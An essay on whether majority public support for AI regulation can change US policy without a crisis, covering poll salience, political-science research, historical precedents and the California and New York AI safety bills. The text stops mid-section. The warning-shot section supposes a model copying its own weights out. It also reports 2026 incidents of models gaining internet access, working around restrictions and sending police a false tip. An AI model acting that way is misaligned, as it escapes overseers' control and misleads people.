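# Can public support for AI regulation change policy without a crisis?

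## What polls show about support for AI regulation and its priority

About 60% to 80% of Americans tell pollsters they want more AI regulation, depending on the question, and this includes majorities of both Republicans and Democrats. But when interviewers ask Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% mention computers or technology of any kind.

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them about it, especially when they vote. Support for AI regulation is a *low-salience majority*, meaning that most people favor the policy but give it little weight when they choose candidates. Political scientists study how far laws move with public opinion, which they call *policy responsiveness*, and they disagree about how much a low-salience majority affects policy. One view is that legislators will ignore it until there is a *focusing event*,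 a sudden and harmful event, such as a nuclear accident, that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that pushes an issue onto the agenda. People who write about AI safety speak of a *warning shot*, an incident short of catastrophe that shows a danger clearly enough to prompt action. The two ideas overlap, but a warning shot might do hardly any damage and might become known only inside a company. Other observers think that legislators already act on AI without a disaster, or expect power bills and lost jobs to make AI a voting issue.

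### How one public gives both answers

A poll question about AI regulation prompts respondents to think about AI, and they can support regulation without giving up anything else, such as a tax cut or a cheaper prescription. An *open-ended question*, which respondents answer in their own words, is a much harder test of priority because they have to think of AI unprompted and name it ahead of inflation, immigration and the president.

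Pollsters may also read out a list of issues and ask how much each one matters, which lets respondents call all of them important, or ask respondents to choose only their top five. A *forced-choice question* makes respondents pick one of the stated alternatives. In AI polling the alternatives are usually rival AI policies, so the answers show which policy people prefer but not how much they care.

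The same people can answer both kinds of question in one poll. In the list of results from The Economist/YouGov (2026), a poll of 1,381 registered voters on October 2–5, an open question on the most important issue comes third, and a question on whether to increase or decrease regulation of AI comes twenty-ninth. Asking about AI regulation first would bias answers to the open question by reminding people of AI.

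Someone can want mandatory tests for AI models and also think grocery prices are the country's worst problem without contradicting themselves. It is harder to judge how much weight a legislator should give each answer, and that depends on the details of the polls.

### Support when the question is about AI

The most detailed evidence comes from an interested party, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stricter rules for advanced AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026. Most of the policy questions were forced choices. In the central one, respondents could choose to require companies to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails against the making of bioweapons and against systems that evade human control. The other option was no regulation, with users bearing all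 responsibility for illegal activity. Respondents chose the mandatory standards by 78% to 8%, and 14% were not sure.

The institute then tested other alternatives. Respondents preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%, required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support was highest on three items that asked people to agree or disagree with a statement: 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The institute concludes that the same majority prefers binding oversight whatever the alternative. It also found little support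 for pre-emption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress does and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

Pollsters with less at stake generally get somewhat lower figures, but still large ones. Fox News (2026), which employs a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together, surveyed 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18 and found that 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, while another 37% called it very urgent. In the same poll, 80% said the rules should put protecting the public interest first, and 19% said promoting innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought government had done too little to regulate AI. In October,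 Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

About as many people worry about the speed of AI development. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% and 8% from a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want new laws, however. Pew also found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, so many people must want rules from a government they doubt can regulate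 well. The public agrees much less about who should regulate AI than about the direction of policy. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate it, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, and only 33% chose a new federal agency.

Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29, found that 71% of respondents prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* found that 81% of voters in toss-up House districts, and 81% in states with competitive Senate races, preferred guardrails to no regulation. The Quinnipiac question is closer to a voting decision, but neither poll question asked people to weigh AI against the economy, so voters could prefer a candidate's position on AI and still vote against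 that candidate over the economy.

### Priority when AI competes with other issues

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans for decades what they think is the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers write down the answers, and staff later sort them into categories. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 10% immigration and 1% "Advancement of computers/technology". The technology share never exceeded 1% from March to September, and in four of those seven months it was too low to round up to 1%.

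Gallup's list has no category that names AI, so that 1% may leave out some people who are worried about it. Someone who fears losing their work to a chatbot may answer "jobs", which Gallup would count under unemployment. But the jobs category also drew only 1% in September, so the total would still be about 2% even if all of those people had AI in mind. Worries about AI could also be counted in larger categories, such as living costs or poor leadership, and nobody can say how many are. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete. Very few of them seem to name this as the nation's main problem.

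More people call AI important when a poll gives them a list of issues. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on October 8–12 which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war in Iran and 35% AI. In the same poll, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026). The same share wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and about eight in ten wanted lowering the cost of living to be a high priority.

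"Priority" means different things in these polls. Two weeks before the October poll, AP-NORC found that eight in ten adults said government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. That question was about goals within AI policy. The October question, which compared AI laws with everything else Congress might do, found about half as much support.

Navigator Research let each respondent choose five issues. In October, 21% chose AI, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. The table compares the four results.

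| What respondents had to do | AI | Living costs |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether Congress should make it a high priority (Sanders and Catalini) | about 40% | about 80% |
| Say whether it is among the issues most important to their vote (EconoTimes) | 35% | 84% |
| Pick five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 21% | 61% |
| Name the country's most important problem unprompted (Gallup; for AI, all computers and technology) | 1% | 13% |

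When poll questions make issues compete more directly, AI's figure falls from about half that of living costs to a third and then to a thirteenth. Some of this drop has little to do with AI, because open-ended questions produce low figures for nearly every issue outside the top few. Education also got 1% in Gallup's September poll, but in a Pew survey from the following weeks, 62% of registered voters called it important to their vote (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Health care got 3% in the Gallup poll and 68% in the Pew survey. A score of 1% therefore does not mean that an issue has no political importance.

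Comparing AI with other issues gives a better sense of its priority. Navigator Research found AI level with crime and taxes in October, and crime, taxes and technology each drew 1% in Gallup's September figures. Two quite different methods therefore place AI beside crime and taxes, which American legislators do not ignore. Unlike AI, however, those issues have had decades to acquire lobbies, committees and a place in party platforms, so AI's similar score may count for less.

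The polls show different trends. The share of people choosing AI in Navigator's top-five question rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest growth of any issue the firm tested in 2026. The share naming AI in Gallup's open-ended question hardly changed between March and September. People have apparently become more likely to choose AI from a list, but not to name it unprompted. The unprompted share may rise later, but ten months of data are not enough to tell.

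### How firm the support is

Some respondents will agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, and the AI Policy Institute's figures seem to reflect it. Its three agree-or-disagree items drew 82% to 86%, its five forced choices on federal oversight drew 62% to 78%, and its three items asking people to support or oppose a single proposal drew 59% to 71%. Bias cannot account for the whole gap, because the items also cover different subjects, and an off switch is easier to like than a formal review process. Still, a figure in the sixties is a better single estimate of public support than 86%.

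Forced-choice questions reduce the temptation to agree with whatever is proposed, but their results depend heavily on the alternative offered. The ban in the institute's poll would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is close to what campaigners mean by a pause in AI development. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but got only 21% against mandatory standards. Roughly four in ten voters therefore back a pause when the only alternative is no regulation, but not when they can choose mandatory standards. The institute interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI ungoverned more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. The 78% support for standards calls for the same caution, because the alternative was no rules at all, a position few legislators defend. The choice between required and voluntary review, which required review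 won by 65% to 22%, is closer to the debate legislators have.

In response to the charge that it wrote questions to suit itself, the institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection, naming drawbacks such as slower innovation. It also says it tried eight framings of federal oversight, and respondents favored oversight by at least five to two in all of them. It publishes the full wording. Its respondents came from opt-in web panels, made up of people who had signed up to take surveys, and such panels can differ from the public in ways that weighting does not fix. The institute responds that in 2023 it paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat a set of its questions and got closely similar results. Polls by Annenberg and Navigator Research offer better reassurance, because they used their own questions and samples and both found support of about two-thirds. If the institute's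 interest inflates its headline figure, it does so by perhaps ten points, which would still leave a large majority in support.

Support for AI regulation can remain high even when a poll question mentions a drawback. A Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults in late September, also reported by EconoTimes, found 86% in favor of independent safety standards even if they slowed development. This is a weaker test than it looks, because nearly two-thirds of the public already thinks AI is developing too fast and would not see a slowdown as a drawback.

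The risk of losing ground to China is a more serious objection to regulation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. However, the word "careful" makes the first option sound appealing, and none of these questions asked respondents to accept higher taxes, higher prices or lower wages. The polls support the claim that the public leans toward caution after hearing a brief version of the other side, but they don't show whether that preference would last through months of advertising by opponents of a particular bill.

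Low public knowledge about AI is another reason to expect opinion to change. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), a third of respondents were not sure which nation was more advanced in developing AI, so their views on the race with China may not be settled. About half of adults do not use chatbots. The Quinnipiac poll released on September 29 also asked voters which party would do a better job on seven issues. On AI, 16% had no opinion and 13% volunteered that there was no difference, so 29% took no side, compared with 10% on the economy.

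Experts share the public's preference for rules, however, so ignorance of AI does not explain it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that both groups worry more about too little government regulation than about too much. They disagree sharply, though, about AI's likely effects. According to The Next Web (2026), 56% of the experts in Pew's 2024 survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

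### Republicans, Democrats and the old

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", and on its main items they are small. In its polling, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans favored the off switch, and 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favored mandatory standards over no regulation. Fox News found a similar gap, 83% to 77%, on putting the public interest ahead of innovation. Other pollsters found much wider gaps. Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and in Annenberg's polling, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that government had done too little.

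The size of the partisan gap probably depends partly on what people are asked to judge. An off switch is not associated with either party, whereas opinions on whether the government has done too little partly reflect views of the administration, which was Republican in 2026. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the question about pace does not mention government and still produced a gap of 22 points. The institute's Republican subgroup also had about 339 people, which implies a margin of error of up to about seven points, too large to distinguish a five-point gap from none.

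Even so, a majority of Republicans favored caution or regulation on every one of these questions. They were more likely than Democrats to support some security measures, such as export controls on AI software and hardware (72% to 61%) and national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%). But in a Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to regulate AI alone, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate regulation with other countries.

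Age divides voters more than party does in the institute's survey. Among those under 35, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Only half of the younger group preferred required review to voluntary review. Fox News likewise found that 69% of voters under 30 thought regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and older. In Pew's February survey, however, adults under 30 were the most likely to predict that AI would harm society, with 48% saying so, compared with 37% of those 50 and older. Young people seem to expect worse from AI but demand less from government about it, and none of these polls shows why.

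Voters don't clearly trust either party on AI. Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead on handling the issue by 42% to 29%, but it recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered that answer. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted to do a good job, and Democrats led by only 23% to 21%. Democrats are now less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. That year, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By February 2026, after a Republican had replaced a Democrat in the White House, the figures were 61% and 74%.

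## The case that majority support needs a crisis

According to these polls, most voters want rules for AI, but very few will punish legislators for failing to pass them. People who think the rules will take a crisis base their argument on this lack of punishment. Regulation would cost a few companies a lot and help everyone else a little, so the companies will fight harder than the public. Organized business usually wins when voters aren't watching, and only a sudden, harmful event makes enough of them watch at once.

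### Why a few firms can outweigh a majority

The point about costs comes from the Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson, who edited *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 book of case studies. In the late 1970s, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson sent students to study how agencies worked, partly to test the theory, which he thought misguided, that industries capture their regulators. DeLong, in *Models of Regulation*, found the book "a bit shapeless", with nine authors on nine regulatory programs. But its last chapter gave political scientists a lasting way to sort policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

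A bill to dredge particular rivers and harbors helps a few places at every taxpayer's expense, while closing a tax loophole takes a lot from a few people and benefits everyone else. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching table, classifies the dredging as "client politics" and the loophole as "entrepreneurial politics". Safety rules for advanced AI also fit the second category, because a handful of developers would pay for the tests and bear the delays, while any protection would be spread over the whole population. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, sets out the same reasoning for clean air, where each citizen gains too little to organize and the costs fall on a small number of companies.

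Wilson calls this politics entrepreneurial, however, because someone has to take up the cause of a public that will not organize itself, and sometimes someone does. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 even though its costs and benefits were distributed in this way. So Wilson's scheme explains why AI rules are hard to pass without showing that they must fail.

For *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers and executive pay in several rich countries. Culpepper concludes, in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Culpepper calls policymaking that voters ignore *quiet politics*. Managers win there through superior lobbying and because legislators defer to their expertise, while campaign donations matter much less. AI developers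 should do well under those conditions, since they know far more about their models than any congressional staff does. An industry confident of winning this way would have little reason to spend heavily on super PACs, so the AI industry's election spending may be a sign that voters are already paying more attention to AI policy.

Quiet politics also works best when business is united. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes individual companies, especially the technology giants, taking over the political role that business associations once played. Governments can then play companies off against one another. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that David Cameron's government in Britain would impose structural reforms on the big banks, each bank stopped defending their common interest and fought for its own. AI developers compete fiercely and do not all want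 the same rules, so governments may be able to divide them too.

Even when business is united, it can lose to public opinion. American Affairs cites a study by the political scientist Mark Smith of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. American Affairs argues that this is because the issues that unite all of business are often salient, which gives politicians an electoral reason to resist. That fits Culpepper's theory, but supporters of AI regulation still need a way to make the issue salient.

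The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains the problem stream as the recognition that something needs fixing, the policy stream as the supply of workable proposals, and the politics stream as the state of elections, interest groups and public mood. Laws pass when the three come together. A focusing event such as a disaster can get a problem recognized in a day, and it often changes the politics as well. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill liability law when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

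Not every disaster has that effect. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found failures as well as successes. Birkland (2018) later called Kingdon's definition of focusing events too broad, and preferred to keep the term for sudden, unpredictable events. The narrower definition matters for AI because almost any bad news about a chatbot could count as a focusing event under the broader one.

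### The arithmetic of a low-salience majority

An example with invented numbers shows how a large majority can still lose. In a district of 300,000 voters, 70% (210,000) favor regulating AI and 30% (90,000) oppose it, but only some on each side will base their vote on this issue. The table shows what a legislator gains or loses by backing regulation.

| Supporters who vote on the issue | Opponents who vote on the issue | Votes gained | Votes lost | Net |
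|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2,100 | 900 | +1,200 |
| 1% | 3% | 2,100 | 2,700 | −600 |
| 2% | 3% | 4,200 | 2,700 | +1,500 |

With a 70–30 split, the majority loses if opponents are more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as likely as supporters to vote on the issue. The 65–22 split that the AI Policy Institute found on required review would raise that threshold to almost three. A higher ratio of supporters to opponents can therefore make up for some lack of intensity.

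The third row illustrates the crisis argument. An event doubles the share of supporters who care enough to vote on AI, and the legislator's incentive reverses. But in the second row, supporters are only 600 votes short, and they would break even if about 1.3% of them voted on AI instead of 1%. Either a disaster or a local campaign could produce those 600 votes. The example probably also overstates the number of opposing votes, since few districts can contain thousands of people who would vote against a candidate for wanting to regulate AI. The industry does have lobbyists and advertising money, which it can use to turn voters against a legislator over some other subject.

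None of the net figures in the table is more than 0.5% of the district's voters, so a legislator in a safe seat can ignore them all.

### How often policy follows opinion

Besides responsiveness, political scientists measure *congruence*, which is whether the policy in force is the one most people want. A state that adopts policies only once support reaches 70% is responsive, but a 60% majority there does not get the policy it wants.

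*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) used national surveys to estimate opinion in each US state on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education, and compared it with state policy. Policy was highly responsive to opinion, even after accounting for other influences, but it matched what the majority wanted only half the time. States were more likely to follow the majority on issues that attracted more attention. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, an update covering seven questions in health and immigration policy, found some improvement, and states were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large. AI regulation has a large majority in favor but doesn't attract the same attention as these issues.

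Votes by individual legislators match public opinion somewhat more often. Matsusaka (2025) found that state legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. The study measures opinion unusually directly because it uses laws that citizens forced to a referendum, so the public's view comes from an election instead of a poll. An earlier draft (Matsusaka 2024) covers 4,094 roll-call votes on 32 laws in nine states. Laws challenged by referendum probably get more public attention than most, so the figure for AI may be lower than 66%.

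In the most pessimistic of the well-known studies, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy once one accounts for affluent citizens and interest groups. They used Gilens's data on 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002, which included estimates of support among Americans at different incomes and whether each policy took effect within four years. If their conclusion were right, the polls on AI would hardly matter.

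Two lines of criticism have weakened it. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 89.6% of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. But policy changes that the affluent wanted and the middle opposed were adopted 37% of the time, compared with 26% when the positions were reversed.

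The other criticism concerns method. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens had looked only at policies where their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this step can hide real responsiveness. The selected policies fall into two groups, those the affluent like more than the poor do and those they like less. Within each group, a policy is more likely to pass as support for it rises. But the policies that the affluent like more have a higher baseline chance of passing and, because of how the groups are defined, relatively little support among the poor. When the two groups are pooled, support from the poor therefore appears to have no effect, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Looking instead at the public as a whole, Enns found that policy followed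 its preferences even after accounting for organized business and other interest groups.

Enns does not show that everyone has equal influence, and says that Gilens's data cannot settle the question. The data don't measure the influence of billionaires, for instance, since the "affluent" in them are people at the 90th percentile of income. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), a reply to earlier criticism from Enns, Gilens argued that ordinary people often get what they want only because richer people want it too. That remains possible, but the claim that majorities have no influence now looks much too strong.

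These studies suggest that majority opinion has a real but weak effect on policy when an issue has low salience. States follow the majority on many issues that never had a disaster, so the studies don't support the claim that policy change requires one. But the 50% figure doesn't mean that AI regulation has an even chance of passing. It includes popular policies that were already in place, while supporters of AI regulation want a new law, and American institutions make it easier to block a law than to pass one. In the data that Branham and colleagues used, many proposals failed even when majorities of both middle-income and affluent people supported them.

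### Four precedents

Nuclear power is the best case for the crisis theory. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no confirmed deaths, but it frightened the country. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. These changes probably would not have happened so quickly without the accident. But the accident strengthened a regulator that Congress had created years before and that already had engineers and legal powers. No federal agency had comparable power over advanced AI when ChatGPT appeared.

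In climate policy, by contrast, elections explain changes in federal law better than disasters do. Americans have lived through many hurricanes, fires and heat waves since the scientist James Hansen warned the Senate about global warming in 1988, and Congress has never passed an economy-wide limit on emissions. In 2010 an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico happened while the Senate was working on a climate bill. If anything, the spill hurt the bill, because its sponsors had been offering more offshore drilling to win over doubtful senators. The largest federal climate law passed in 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House. It relied mainly on subsidies, and Congress repealed much of it in 2025 after Republicans took over.

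Tobacco regulation came without any one disaster to prompt it. Smoking killed people slowly and out of sight, and the turning points were a Surgeon General's report in 1964, years of local campaigning for smoke-free places, leaked company documents, and lawsuits by the states that ended in a huge settlement in 1998. Full federal regulation came only in 2009, 45 years after the report, when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. That delay is the best reply to the tobacco example for those who believe regulation needs a crisis, because someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait for the slow route, even if it works.

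California passed its 2018 privacy law quickly and didn't need a disaster to do it. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid for a campaign that collected more than 600,000 signatures to put strict privacy rules on the November ballot. California's legislature can't easily amend a measure passed by voters, so technology companies preferred an ordinary statute. Legislators passed one unanimously on June 28, the last day on which Mactaggart could withdraw the measure. A scandal also helped. In March the public had learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and a few weeks later Facebook stopped funding the opposition campaign. But the ballot measure set the deadline. Matsusaka, in *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy*, found the same effect more generally. Across ten issues in all 50 states, policy matched majority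 opinion 59% of the time, and the match was about 17 to 19 percent higher where citizens could put measures on the ballot. Only some states allow this, and there is no federal equivalent.

Of the four, only nuclear power clearly needed an event, and privacy had one that helped.

### Would a warning shot work?

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether an AI incident would do for their cause what Three Mile Island did for nuclear safety. The optimists think a sufficiently clear incident would. Suppose a company caught a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server. That would show both that the model could evade control and that it had tried to, and would be much harder to dismiss than a laboratory experiment. Optimists can also point to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which was not a disaster but was followed within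 a year by congressional hearings, an executive order from President Biden and an international summit in Britain. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the attention did not guarantee lasting rules.

Skeptics answer that people have to understand an incident before it can persuade them. If an AI system running hospital equipment caused deaths in several cities, early reports might blame a power failure in one place and a faulty update in another, and most people would have moved on by the time investigators found the common cause. If an incident is harmless, the company fixes the fault, and anyone who was not already worried sees a bug that engineers dealt with. On this view, advocates have to explain the danger in advance, because an incident will persuade mostly those who have already heard the explanation.

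This objection to the crisis theory is weaker than it seems, because Kingdon's streams already imply that an event achieves little unless a proposal and political support are already in place. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, likewise says that such events work differently at different times and in different policy areas. The practical disagreement is about how much of the result to credit to the event rather than the preparation.

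A more troubling objection is that an incident could make policy worse. Frightened governments might write rules that bind the most careful developers and leave reckless ones alone, or take over AI development themselves. After a large AI-assisted cyberattack, people would naturally demand better AI to defend against the next one. An impressive military use of AI would probably make rival governments want more of it. The Gulf oil spill shows that even a disaster that seems to support a cause can upset the bargain a bill depends on. The optimists' only good general reply is to have a sensible bill ready.

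### Two incidents in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed the kind of behavior that safety researchers had long warned about. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said it now trains such models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

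On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Fortune* reported in October that one model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police in July. The police site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

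These incidents fit the definition of a warning shot quite well. They fit the definition of a focusing event badly, because they did little damage and the companies knew about them before the public did. They changed behavior mainly inside the companies, which tightened their own controls without waiting for a law.

Legislators did much less. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The bill was probably too broad to have been drafted in response to a pause that began on September 20, and it came before Anthropic's report. It has not become law. In November, according to *Reason* magazine, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. *Newsweek* reported that in early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again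 urged a pause in development. Both statements followed the two disclosures, but Sanders and Casar had already been making the same case, so the timing is poor evidence that the incidents changed anyone's mind.

It is also unclear whether the incidents changed public opinion. The share of people who put AI among their top five issues in Navigator Research's polling rose between September and October, but it had risen just as much the month before, and the midterm campaign was under way throughout. Supporters of the crisis theory can fairly say that neither incident was harmful enough to test it. That defense would be stronger if they said in advance how much harm would be enough, because otherwise they can explain away every incident that Congress ignores.

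## The case that legislators act without a crisis

California and New York each passed a safety law for the most advanced AI models in 2025, without a disaster forcing them to. In the same year, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from enforcing AI laws. People who think legislators will act on what most voters want, even when the issue is a low priority for those voters, cite all three as evidence. But public opinion was only one influence in each case, and both state laws require much less of companies than the bills their sponsors first wrote.

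### California and New York

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of other companies' models if the changes cost at least $10 million (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes and be able to shut down any model they controlled. The state attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

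Both sides had polls to show that voters agreed with them. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute (2024) described the bill to Californians as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions". It also gave opponents' arguments, including that the bill would push companies out of the state. It found 59% in favor and 20% against. The California Chamber of Commerce then publicized a poll of likely voters that found more opposition than support. The *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo SB 1047* (2024), which appears to describe that poll, reports 28% in favor and 46% against. Respondents had read that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could make companies leave and take jobs with them.

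Both questions mentioned companies leaving, so that argument alone doesn't explain the gap. The word "burdensome" assumes what the Chamber wanted to prove, and "appropriate precautions" favors the other side because hardly anyone opposes them. The institute later agreed with an economist who opposed the bill on the wording of another poll. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten favored the bill. This is the best of these polls, and it suggests the institute was closer to the truth than the Chamber. Still, in each of the earlier polls, more than a fifth of respondents took no side even after reading the arguments, and when so many people have no settled view of a bill, a governor can find a poll to support almost any decision.

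The bill passed easily in the legislature. The American Prospect reported that the Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 and that the Assembly's first count on the final version was 41 to 9. Opposition was much stronger outside the legislature. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) described resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the industry group Chamber of Progress, lists AI researchers and business associations among the opponents. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some critics were wrong about what the bill required, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that such errors influenced the final amendments.

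Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by risk. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". But he also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (quoted in California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto*).

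On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise the state on AI rules. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote those ideas into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

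New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it by large margins in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (law, as amended) |
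|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| State can sue over the catastrophic harm itself | Yes | No | No |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

Public opinion can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the next, because it hardly changed. Majorities of Californians supported safety rules in 2024, and Carnegie California (2025) found the same the following year in a survey of 1,601 adults. Newsom's stated objection to the first bill can't explain it either, because SB 53, which he signed, also selects models by computing power, with the same threshold of 10^26 calculations.

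Expert advice and industry consent both changed between SB 1047 and SB 53, and their effects are hard to separate because the experts recommended the kind of rules that companies could accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta fought it much less than they had fought SB 1047. In New York, Governor Hochul had no expert panel but also held out for a version of the state's bill that large developers could accept, which suggests that industry consent mattered more. Public support probably matters earlier, by making it politically safe for ordinary legislators to vote for AI safety bills. That would help explain why these bills keep passing by wide margins and then face their most serious opposition in the governor's office.

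### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans were using a procedure that lets budget measures pass with a simple majority, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would qualify.

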